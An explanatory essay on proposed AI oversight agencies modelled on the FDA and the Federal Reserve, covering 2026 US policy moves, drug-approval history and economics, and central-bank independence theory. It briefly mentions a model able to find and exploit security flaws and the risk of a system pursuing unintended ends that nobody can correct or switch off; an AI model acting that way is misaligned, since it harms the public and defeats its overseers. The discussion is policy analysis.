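# Expert oversight agencies for AI modelled on central banks and drug regulators

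## What is being proposed?

An expert oversight agency for artificial intelligence would be a government body of specialists, somewhat independent of day-to-day politics, with authority over the companies that build the most capable AI models. It might decide whether a company may release a model, inspect the company while it builds and runs one, or do both. The United States has no such agency. People who want one usually compare it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines may go on sale, or the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also supervises banks.

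On 6 May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the Trump administration was studying an executive order on AI models that might expose computer networks to attack. Such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). This reversed the position of Trump's advisers, who had criticised licensing regimes for AI as a needless burden, according to Nusca's *Trump's AI policies sound oh so familiar* (2026).

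It was also short-lived. The next day the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, promised on social media a strategy that "empowers America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", which Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* describes as a rescue operation. A draft of the order leaked later that month. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) quotes a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Taken literally, Hassett's remark describes a strict rule that keeps a model off the market until somebody shows it to be safe, and the draft contained no such rule.

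### The models and the harms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out errands on a computer. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, add that such models are expensive to develop and that attackers can also exploit their useful abilities.

The White House was responding to the risk of hacking. In spring 2026 the developer Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the public after its own tests showed that the model could find and exploit security flaws throughout the digital economy, according to *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Other proposals address biological weapons, out of concern that a model might supply expertise that a would-be attacker lacks.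 The law firm Pillsbury's account of a 2023 Senate hearing lists the ability to create novel biological agents as one possible test for whether a model should need a licence.

Another risk is loss of human control, in which a system pursues ends its developer did not intend and nobody can reliably correct it or switch it off. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders gave this as a reason for legislation in September 2026. He proposed an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which go well beyond what a licensing agency would do.

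The harm a proposal prioritises affects the kind of agency it recommends. Officials who worry mainly about hacking have reason to want secret tests by people who know how to hack, and the leaked draft assigned classified evaluations to the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service. Görgen objects that this is very unlike the FDA, whose evaluations are public and whose decisions a company can challenge in court.

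### Permission, supervision and insulation

The slogans "an FDA for AI" and "a Fed for AI" combine three things that a legislature could enact separately. The first is permission before release, which means a company may not offer a model until an official approves it. The second is supervision, which means officials continually inspect the company and can demand information and corrections, whether or not it is releasing a product. The third is insulation, which means rules that keep politicians from dictating particular decisions. The best-known such rule is removal protection, under which an official may be dismissed only for stated causes, such as misconduct, and not over policy.

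The FDA is the model for requiring permission before a product is sold. It also does some supervising, since it inspects factories, orders follow-up studies, collects reports of side effects and can take a drug off the market. At least on paper, it isn't insulated from politics, because it belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services and a president can dismiss its commissioner at will. Any independence it has comes from the statutes that govern it, the public comment it must take on its rules, and the courts.

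The Federal Reserve works in nearly the opposite way. A bank needs a charter to open, but it generally doesn't need the Fed's permission for each new loan or account it offers. Instead, the Fed monitors banks as they operate. Carpenter and Ezell note that bank regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each institution every quarter, down to what a bank holding company spends on outside lawyers, and that US government agencies together employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The Fed's governors also have removal protection, which is now rare. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, but it made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its long tradition of independence. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, observes that no AI agency could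 claim such a tradition.

An AI regulator modelled on the FDA would not be apolitical, while one modelled on the Fed would be more insulated from politics but would not necessarily require approval before release. Mukunda cares most about the insulation. He argues that companies with heavy capital needs and long horizons can plan around rules they dislike, but not around rules that change every four years or at a president's whim. That is a reason for keeping officials in place, whether they approve models one by one or only inspect the firms.

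### How the idea got here

Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, was the first to set out the drug comparison in full. He sketched it in a blog post in March 2016 and developed it in a law review article, *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He acknowledges the influence of Ryan Calo, a legal scholar who had proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014.

Tutt was thinking of machine-learning systems in cars, operating theatres and power grids, whose failures even their makers struggle to explain. His proposed agency would sort algorithms into classes by how predictable and explainable they are, and leave most of them alone. It would set performance standards and could require companies to disclose how their systems work and what errors to expect. Only certain algorithms, in certain uses, would need its permission before deployment.

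Tutt's worked example is the self-driving car. The developer would have to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the car is involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he takes from US traffic statistics for 2012. The agency could also approve an algorithm for motorways alone, and the law could then punish anyone who used it for anything else.

The example is persuasive because everything in it can be counted. A car has one job, human drivers supply the baseline, and fatal crashes are noticed. A general-purpose model has no single job and no ready human baseline, and its failures can go unnoticed. Tutt anticipated some of this. He noted that one algorithm might someday both drive a car and fly an aircraft, and that buyers could copy and modify code for uses its author never imagined. He concluded that a single central agency should oversee algorithms, so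 that the same software would not face one rule in a car and another in a drone. Later critics conclude from the same observations that approval does not suit AI at all.

Tutt also argued from the FDA's history. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. He wanted Congress to create the AI agency before AI caused a similar disaster.

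The proposal, previously made in law reviews, reached the Senate on 16 May 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University; and Christina Montgomery of IBM (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman proposed a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away" (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment. He separately listed "a nimble monitoring agency" with authority "to call things back" (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*).

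Altman and Marcus made different proposals. Altman's licence would cover "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and would be something like a bank's charter, which a company holds and can lose. Marcus's review would apply to a particular product before its public release. On Pillsbury's account, the developer would have to make a safety case, showing through argument that the benefits outweigh the harms.

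Many more licensing schemes were proposed after the hearing. Some would have covered training models, some deploying them, and some running large data centres. Libertarian writers quickly opposed them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was also suspicious. It warned in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* that an approval regime could decay into "check-box certification" and give companies an opening for regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. This worry was reasonable, because the head of a leading developer was among those asking for licensing.

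Mythos revived the idea in 2026. In the week of Hassett's interview, the New York Times reported that Trump was considering a government veto over new models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) called this deeply concerning. Opponents also used the drug comparison. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gave the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure until 1978. It cited estimates that delays to drugs of this type caused thousands of deaths a year. This is an objection to false rejection, which includes delaying a product that should have been released as well as refusing it. The American Enterprise Institute made the more basic objection that a drug's chemical properties are fixed and its risks measurable, unlike those of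 an AI model.

Proposals for an oversight agency continued after Wiles's reassurances. In June, eight days after OpenAI published its own framework, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By July the administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). American brokerage firms police themselves through FINRA, under government oversight. Members of Congress and outside experts have since proposed agencies with several other designs.

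### Approval regulation, and what falls short of it

Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate has relied on "vague metaphors". They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take all or part of that step. This definition excludes gatekeepers that can refuse entry without looking at test results, and regulators that receive test results but cannot refuse entry.

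Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and Trump later revoked, shows how a reporting rule differs from approval regulation. It required developers of certain powerful models to report safety test results to the government. Suppose a developer's tests had found that a new model gave real help with making a dangerous pathogen. Once the developer reported this, it would have complied with the rule and could have released the model the same day. Under approval regulation, it would have had to wait for officials, who could have refused, asked for more tests or allowed a restricted release. If the developer had also been required to publish the results, more people would have known of the danger, but the developer would still have decided whether to release the model.

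Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also does not require government approval of new models. Under the order, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials have no authority to block a launch if they dislike what they find (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

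The veto changes how firms test even when nobody uses it, an argument Carpenter and Ezell base on economic models of drug approval. The regulator will usually want stronger evidence than the firm would, so the firm runs more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. A drug company also earns most from its newest products, so it will soon need the regulator's goodwill again and has reason to behave well even while its current drugs are selling. Most of the system's cost comes from the experiments rather than the official decision at the end. A reporting duty does much less to encourage thorough testing and may even discourage some of it, since a developer that looks less hard for trouble has less to report.

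None of this makes approval regulation right for AI. Ezell and Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA's power over drugs, think a simple copy of the FDA's approval system would fit frontier models badly, though they say better tests and a different industry structure could change that.

### What such an agency would have to settle

The FDA regulates, roughly, molecules. An AI agency could regulate models, but other firms can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after release, and it is unclear how much change makes a new product. The agency could instead regulate training runs, data centres or companies. Theft is another reason to start oversight before release, because someone could steal and use a model that its developer never released, whereas a failed drug on a laboratory shelf endangers few people.

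The agency also needs evidence that it can act on. Tutt's crash rate is a number that can be compared with a threshold. But much current testing of frontier models is red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. To turn their findings into a yes-or-no decision, someone must judge how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

Such an agency's powers could range from collecting documents and ordering corrections to refusing a release or recalling a model already in use. Marcus wanted it to have powers at both ends of that range. The June order provides for early access and leaves the rest to the companies' cooperation.

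The last design question is how officials are appointed and dismissed. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2026) favours a commission of about five members over a single head. He would prefer the commission to be independent, but thinks that after *Slaughter* Congress probably lacks the constitutional authority to make it so. As a fallback, he suggests that the president publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause, though he concedes that nobody could enforce this.

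## How does a drug regulator decide what may be sold?

No company may market a prescription drug in the United States until the FDA has declared it safe and effective for a particular use. Drug companies therefore spend years producing evidence for the FDA's staff, even though the agency lacks the job protection that Sunstein wants for an AI commission.

### One drug's route to market

Gleevec (imatinib) is a pill for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a life-threatening blood cancer. The company developing a drug like this first tests it on animals, then files an investigational new drug application, which describes how it wants to test the drug on people. The FDA can change or stop the trials if it judges the drug unsafe or ineffective.

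Trials on people normally come in three phases, and the FDA gives a typical size for each. Phase I checks for basic toxicity in 20 to 80 people, usually healthy volunteers. Phase II tests whether the drug works by giving it to a few dozen to about 300 patients with the disease, often alongside others who take a placebo or a different medicine. The company and the FDA then try to agree on the design of phase III, in which several hundred to about 3,000 people take the drug. Phase III tests the drug at different doses, in different kinds of patient and in combination with other drugs.

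The trials get larger partly because small groups rarely reveal rare side effects. A side effect that affects one patient in a thousand has about an 8 per cent chance of appearing among 80 people and a 95 per cent chance among 3,000. Even a trial of 3,000 would probably not reveal one that affects one patient in ten thousand.

The developer then submits a new drug application, which, according to Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, must include reports on all studies, data and analyses, along with a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. If it does, a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians, pharmacologists and others reviews the evidence. Each reviewer writes a separate evaluation for more senior officials to consider. For a novel or doubtful drug, the agency may also consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually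 takes.

The reviewers work from the company's own data, which the company has an incentive to distort. FDA inspectors therefore visit trial sites and compare what the doctors reported with medical records and laboratory results. The agency says it carries out 300 to 400 of these inspections a year. In about 3 per cent of them, inspectors find deviations, such as falsified data, that are serious enough for formal action.

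Officials also review the label, which tells doctors how to use the drug and limits what the company can claim in its advertising. They inspect the factory, since the pills on sale must match the pills in the trials. Finally, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining what is wrong. A company that receives this letter can supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or withdraw its application.

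The FDA accepts that every drug has side effects, and calls a drug "safe" when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. Side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a treatment for leukaemia.

The FDA approved Gleevec by a shorter route, based on three large phase II studies showing that it could greatly reduce the number of cancerous cells in the blood and bone marrow. That reduction is a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure that doctors expect to predict longer or better life. The FDA accepts such measures under a procedure called accelerated approval, for serious illnesses that lack a satisfactory treatment. The company has to keep testing the drug after it goes on sale, and the agency can withdraw its approval if the later results don't show the expected benefit.

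Even after an ordinary approval, companies must report side effects, and the FDA may require new studies or a stronger warning on the label.

### Two disasters and two laws

In 1937 a company didn't have to prove anything before it sold a medicine. The chief chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, though articles in medical journals had already linked diethylene glycol to kidney damage.

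Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people in 1937, many of them children with sore throats. Selling the drug had been legal, and the FDA could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Ballentine (1981) explains in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* that the agency would have had no charge to bring if the company had called it a "solution". Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles. They and local officials recovered all but six of the 240 gallons made, and those six gallons caused the deaths.

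The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. But an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

The second disaster happened mostly abroad. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused more than ten thousand birth defects worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to clear it for sale, using powers the agency already had under the 1938 law. Americans still took it, because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for experimental use with little supervision. About 20,000 patients had received thalidomide this way by 1962, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*.

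In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which required a company to prove that its drug worked, not just that it was safe. The company also had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA. It then had to wait for the agency to approve the drug, whereas before it could sell the drug if the agency didn't object.

The main new requirement, proof of efficacy, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety. It was Senator Estes Kefauver's remedy for drug companies charging high prices for new medicines of doubtful value, on which he had been holding hearings since 1959. An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that thalidomide could have reached the American market even under the 1962 rules. It also notes that Kelsey's review was unfinished and that the FDA might eventually have approved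 the drug. Both points are fair, but they don't apply to the controls on trials, which dealt directly with how Americans had come to take the drug.

Since 1962, the company has borne the burden of proof, and unresolved doubt has counted against it. This is unusual even within the FDA. Carpenter (2024) observes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the agency mostly inspects food and doesn't approve each product before sale.

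### When is a product safe enough?

A regulator can make two kinds of mistake, and a simple rule weighs one against the other. Suppose that approving a safe product brings a benefit B, approving an unsafe one does harm H, and refusing a product brings neither. If p is the probability that the product is safe, approval is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average. That is more than zero, and the regulator should approve, when

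p > H / (H + B).

If the harm from an unsafe product is four times the benefit of a safe one, a product needs at least an 80 per cent chance of being safe to be approved. One with a 50 per cent chance would be rejected.

Now suppose a test passes 90 per cent of safe products and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. If 1,000 products are tested and half are safe, 450 safe products and 50 unsafe ones will pass. A product that passes therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and the regulator should approve it. One that fails has a 10 per cent chance, and the regulator should refuse it.

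The regulator will still make 100 mistakes, 50 of them false approvals and 50 false rejections. If each benefit counts as 1 and each harm as 4, the good approvals add 450 and the bad ones subtract 200, for a net gain of 250. Approving all 1,000 products untested would produce a net loss of 1,500, and rejecting them all would produce no gain or loss.

The company makes the same calculation using its own gains and losses. If an unsafe product would cost it only half as much in lawsuits and lost sales as a safe one would earn, its bar is one-third. It would therefore launch without testing if there were a 50 per cent chance that the product was safe. Once a regulator with an 80 per cent bar has a veto, the company can't earn anything until it pays for the test. Carpenter and Ezell expect a veto to produce this extra testing.

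Weaker tests need to be repeated. Suppose a product is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and a test passes 70 per cent of safe products and 30 per cent of unsafe ones. One pass raises the chance that the product is safe to only 70 per cent. A second, independent pass raises it to about 84 per cent, which meets the threshold for approval. The FDA has traditionally asked for at least two adequate and well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*.

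The regulator also has to know about the tests a product failed. An unsafe product that undergoes the stronger test ten times, with independent results, has a 65 per cent chance of passing at least once. A company that could hide its failures would submit only the pass. Hiding failures is hard with drugs, because a company must register a drug with the FDA before testing it on people, and trials involve hospitals, doctors and outside statisticians.

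The hardest part is deciding how large H, the harm from a bad drug, and B, the benefit from a good one, are. For dying patients with no other treatment, the possible benefit is large compared with the harm. If H is half of B, the drug needs only a one-in-three chance of being safe to clear the bar, which is roughly the case for approving a drug like Gleevec early. Officials may also set the bar too high for private reasons, because the public blames them for a bad drug on the market but largely overlooks the people who die waiting for a good one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". An official who treats the harm as ten times the benefit sets the bar at 91 per cent and rejects a product that is 90 per cent likely to be safe.

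### What did the 1962 law cost?

The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to find out whether the FDA's approval standards were too strict. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a single chemical never before sold as a medicine. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

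The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law, so Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted each year's new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. For the years after 1962, it predicted about 41 a year. Peltzman attributed the entire gap between this prediction and the actual number to the law. As a check, he compared the United States with Britain. The United States had introduced 13 per cent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

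Peltzman argued that those drugs were not the useless ones, whose loss would matter little. If advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of the new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but on the whole they held up. He also used the American Medical Association's drug evaluations, counting a drug as doubtful if the association questioned whether it worked or seemed to know of a cheaper alternative. By this count, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

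That is a fall from 20 per cent to about 10 per cent, the evidence in the paper most favourable to the law. Peltzman answered that patients had never spent much on the doubtful drugs. He estimated that the law cost consumers $300–400 million a year in good drugs they never got, and another $50 million in higher prices from reduced competition. It saved them at most $100–150 million in wasted spending, which he thought he should cut by more than half because doctors soon abandon drugs that don't work. The net effect was like a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on Americans' spending on medicines.

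Policy experts gave this line of research an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive. Some of that skepticism was deserved, because the equation rests on 15 annual observations and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation accounts for that earlier fall, but anything else that changed around 1962 would look like an effect of the law. Thalidomide alone could have made companies and doctors more careful. The British figures partly counter this objection, because Britain had its own thalidomide disaster and its supply of new drugs held up much better.

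I'ts the welfare calculation that looks weaker.

Peltzman says his method is inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs. He covers those, and drug safety generally, in a separate study. The paper is therefore about ordinary medicines, and arguments about rare disasters can't rely on it.

Peltzman's analysis may also miss a benefit that builds up slowly. In an interview for Pharmaceutical Executive's *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter suggests that compulsory testing creates a more trustworthy market. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski for a similar point, that little was known about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Peltzman noted that if official approval made buyers more confident, demand for new drugs could rise and companies might introduce more of them,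 but up to 1970 they introduced fewer. His paper is good evidence that the law sharply reduced the supply of new drugs, but weaker evidence that patients were worse off overall.

Critics also blame deaths on the delay to propranolol and other beta blockers, and some estimate that FDA delays in general have caused tens of thousands of deaths per decade. Such estimates need some care because they start from a drug that turned out to work, which officials didn't yet know. A full account would also include the drugs that Europe approved first and regretted, such as thalidomide. The ten-year wait for approval in high blood pressure also didn't keep propranolol out of reach, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions. This doesn't mean that no one died because of the delays, but a list of good drugs that arrived late can't show by itself that the FDA's standard for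 approval was too high.

More recent evidence supports the critics. *Peltzman Revisited*, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, credits the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 with unprecedented net benefits. A pandemic is a special case, though, because each week of delay does so much harm.

The FDA has also changed since Peltzman wrote. A former official reports in Asterisk's *Reputation (FDA's Version)* that the agency no longer lags behind Europe and has recently been the world's fastest drug reviewer. Drug company fees, introduced in 1992 with target dates for decisions, paid for many of the extra staff.

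### Faster approval and unfinished studies

Around 2008 Carpenter led a study arguing that the FDA's rush to meet its target dates led to more safety problems once drugs were on sale. The former official recalls that colleagues at the agency were busy disputing it. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites other research that links faster approvals with more safety problems later. Such a link doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, because the drugs that officials hurry through tend to be for sicker patients.

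Faster approval routes leave officials with less evidence. The FDA approved 20 new drugs in 2008, eight of them after expedited review. According to *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, the expedited drugs spent a median of 5.1 years in clinical development, compared with 7.5 years for the rest. Companies had tested whether the expedited drugs worked in a median of 104 patients, compared with 580 for the others.

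To fill some of the gaps, the FDA attached 85 commitments to the 20 drugs, each for a further study after approval. By 2013 the companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31 per cent, and had submitted another eight for review. Over the same period five of the drugs received a new or expanded boxed warning, the most serious kind that a label can carry. Twenty drugs from one year is a small sample, and some of the studies may have needed more than five years.

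Companies' record is somewhat better in larger counts. A New England Journal of Medicine analysis followed 614 postmarketing studies that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010, and found 54 per cent complete after five to six years, according to MedShadow's *Required Postmarketing Studies For New Drugs*. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70 per cent of open requirements were on schedule in the 2024 fiscal year, by the FDA's own figures. But it also reports that companies had fulfilled only 35 per cent of the 316 requirements set in 2018 and were late on another 24 per cent.

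The most favourable result appeared in July 2026. Maximilian Siebert of the Harvard-MIT Center for Regulatory Science and colleagues found that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials, or 86 per cent, for drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study*. This figure is not directly comparable with the others, because Siebert's team counted safety and efficacy trials over eight years, while the FDA sets about 300 requirements of all kinds in a single year.

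The FDA's weak legal powers explain part of the older record. Until 2007, it could only ask companies to promise further studies (Mezher 2017, *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*). Congress then let it require these studies and fine companies that failed to comply. Yet the results were still poor for drugs approved in 2008, after that change.

I think the better explanation is the loss of the veto.

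A company that delays a study before approval delays its own sales. After approval, it is already selling the drug, and the FDA's strongest threat is to withdraw a medicine that patients are using. According to the AI Now Institute, the agency's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on the market. A 2023 law moved some of the pressure back to the stage before approval. For drugs on the accelerated route, it gave the FDA more authority to make sure that the confirming trial is under way before approval, according to Consultant Live.

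### Why companies take the FDA seriously

The FDA has fewer resources than most government agencies, and the companies it regulates are rich. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) argues that the agency can still regulate them because its legal powers and its reputation strengthen each other. Reputation here means the beliefs that different audiences hold about an organisation. The public may see the FDA as a protector, scientists may see it as expert, and drug companies may fear it as a policeman.

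Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power. Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example about how a factory must operate. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto, and the FDA often exercises it without acting. A company may drop a promising drug after phase II because it expects a refusal, so no refusal appears in the record. Conceptual power is the ability to set the terms in which other people think. For example, regulators around the world have copied the three-phase trial.

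Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that Kelsey's refusal of thalidomide did more for the agency's public standing than anything else. In July 1962, with the drug bill in trouble, staff of Kefauver's subcommittee leaked the story to the Washington Post, which presented Kelsey as a heroine. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and the bill, which the FDA had helped to draft, passed in October. On Carpenter's account, drug laws need more than a disaster. In both 1937 and 1962, officials and their allies in Congress had proposals ready, and the agency had just shown that it could do its job.

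The theory explains why the FDA responded to some critics more than others, which a simple account of pressure does not. Economists complained for years about the drug lag, with little effect. In the 1980s patients with AIDS and cancer demanded faster access to experimental treatments, and the FDA changed its procedures. Carpenter argues that the patients, unlike the economists, threatened the agency's moral reputation, its claim to be protecting people.

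Carpenter's theory that the FDA acts to protect its reputation offers an alternative to two familiar views of the agency. He argues that it isn't simply a servant of the industry, which opposed many of its new powers, or simply obstructive, since it has been flexible about drugs for HIV and cancer. But a concern for reputation can explain strictness and leniency equally well, so the theory is hard to disprove unless someone can predict which audience will matter most. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, praises Carpenter's history but finds the book less useful on what motivates regulators.

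An agency's reputation can also decline while its statute stays the same. The share of Americans who said that the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective fell from 61 per cent in 2000 to 36 per cent in 2006. Between those years, the agency was slow to act on evidence that the painkiller Vioxx was causing heart attacks and strokes. More recently, it has lost an estimated 15 per cent of its employees to staff cuts, and its political leaders have overruled its remaining reviewers.

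## Why are central banks kept independent, and does the reason apply to AI?

Central banks are independent so that politicians can't overrule their experts, as the FDA's political leaders have recently done to the agency's reviewers. Economists have an unusually precise argument for this independence. It applies even to a government that has good advice and wants exactly what the public wants, so it doesn't depend on central bankers being smarter or more honest than politicians.

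### A promise that nobody believes

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. A government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But people can see that once the houses are up, the government will do better to build the defences than to let the houses flood, so they build there anyway. Paying for the defences is sensible once the houses exist, but the country would have been better off if the government had been unable to change its mind. Economists call this a commitment problem.

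Robert Barro and David Gordon gave the version for inflation in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983). Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour is cheap, firms hire more people and output rises. The government likes the extra output but dislikes inflation. Let π be inflation and πᵉ expected inflation. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

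L = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here a is the weight on the harm from inflation, and b is the value of the extra output that a surprise brings.

The government chooses π after firms and workers have fixed wages, so it takes πᵉ as given. A little more inflation adds to the loss at the rate aπ and reduces it at the rate b. The government therefore raises inflation until aπ = b, or π = b/a. But firms and workers can work this out too, so they expect b/a from the start. Inflation doesn't surprise them, and output doesn't rise. The country ends up with inflation of b/a and a loss of b²/(2a).

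With a = 2 and b = 4, inflation is 2 and the loss is 4. If people had believed a promise of zero inflation and the government had kept it, the loss would have been zero.

| People expect inflation of | The government delivers | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 |

A government that people trust is tempted to cheat, because it can do better still by creating inflation they don't expect (second row). Good intentions are not enough. If people expect inflation and the government refuses to supply it, wages turn out too high, firms lay off workers, and the loss is twice as large as if the government had given in (last row).

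Barro and Gordon also asked whether a government could rely on its reputation. Suppose that after a broken promise people expect inflation of 2 for one year, then trust the government again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains the government 4 this year and loses it 4 next year. Any government that cares even slightly less about next year than this year will cheat, so nobody believes the promise. People might believe a promise of higher inflation. The lowest inflation the government can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight it gives to next year. The less the government cares about next year, the higher this rate is. It is about 0.1 when q is 0.9, and about 0.67 when q is 0.5, perhaps because an election is close.

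### A banker stricter than the public

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 8 instead of the public's 2, inflation falls from 2 to 4/8, or 0.5. The loss, measured with the public's own weights, falls from 4 to 0.25.

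In Rogoff's fuller model, which includes shocks such as a jump in the price of oil, the ideal banker is stricter about inflation than the public, but not infinitely strict. After a shock, the public would accept some temporary inflation to protect jobs, and a very strict banker would allow too little. Without shocks, the strictest possible banker would be best.

The appointment also has to last. If a government could dismiss the banker, or threaten to, whenever surprise inflation looked convenient, the appointment would not solve the original problem. This is the economic case for protecting central bankers from removal and giving them long terms.

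### Did independence lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. The inflation averages cover 1955 to 1988, according to a Macmillan textbook chart of the data, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected the level or variability of growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

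That is close to what Barro and Gordon's model predicts, in which a country that solves the commitment problem gets lower inflation without giving up output. It fits Rogoff's trade-off less well, because a strict central banker should have caused bigger swings in growth.

The comparison covers only sixteen countries, though, and it can't separate the effect of independence from the effect of whatever led a country to choose it. West Germans, for example, had a very independent central bank and low inflation, but they also remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. A public that hates inflation might punish politicians for it under any arrangement. The economist Adam Posen similarly argued in the 1990s that low inflation depends on a financial industry willing to fight for it politically.

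Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, points to an awkward case for the interest-group explanation. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he asks why Britain's Labour Party, rather than the party closer to finance, made the Bank independent. One possible answer is that voters distrusted Labour on inflation, so Labour gained most from giving up control. If so, independence did change what people believed, but Labour still had to want low inflation first.

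Measures of central bank independence also have a problem, because they mix insulation from politics with instructions about what the bank should do. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists three things that researchers look at: whether the board is isolated from politics, whether the bank can refuse to finance government deficits, and whether price stability is its main goal. The third is an instruction. A bank can score well partly because a legislature told it to fight inflation, and low inflation may then result as much from that instruction as from the bankers' job security. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti add that actual independence depends on informal arrangements with the rest of government as well as on the law.

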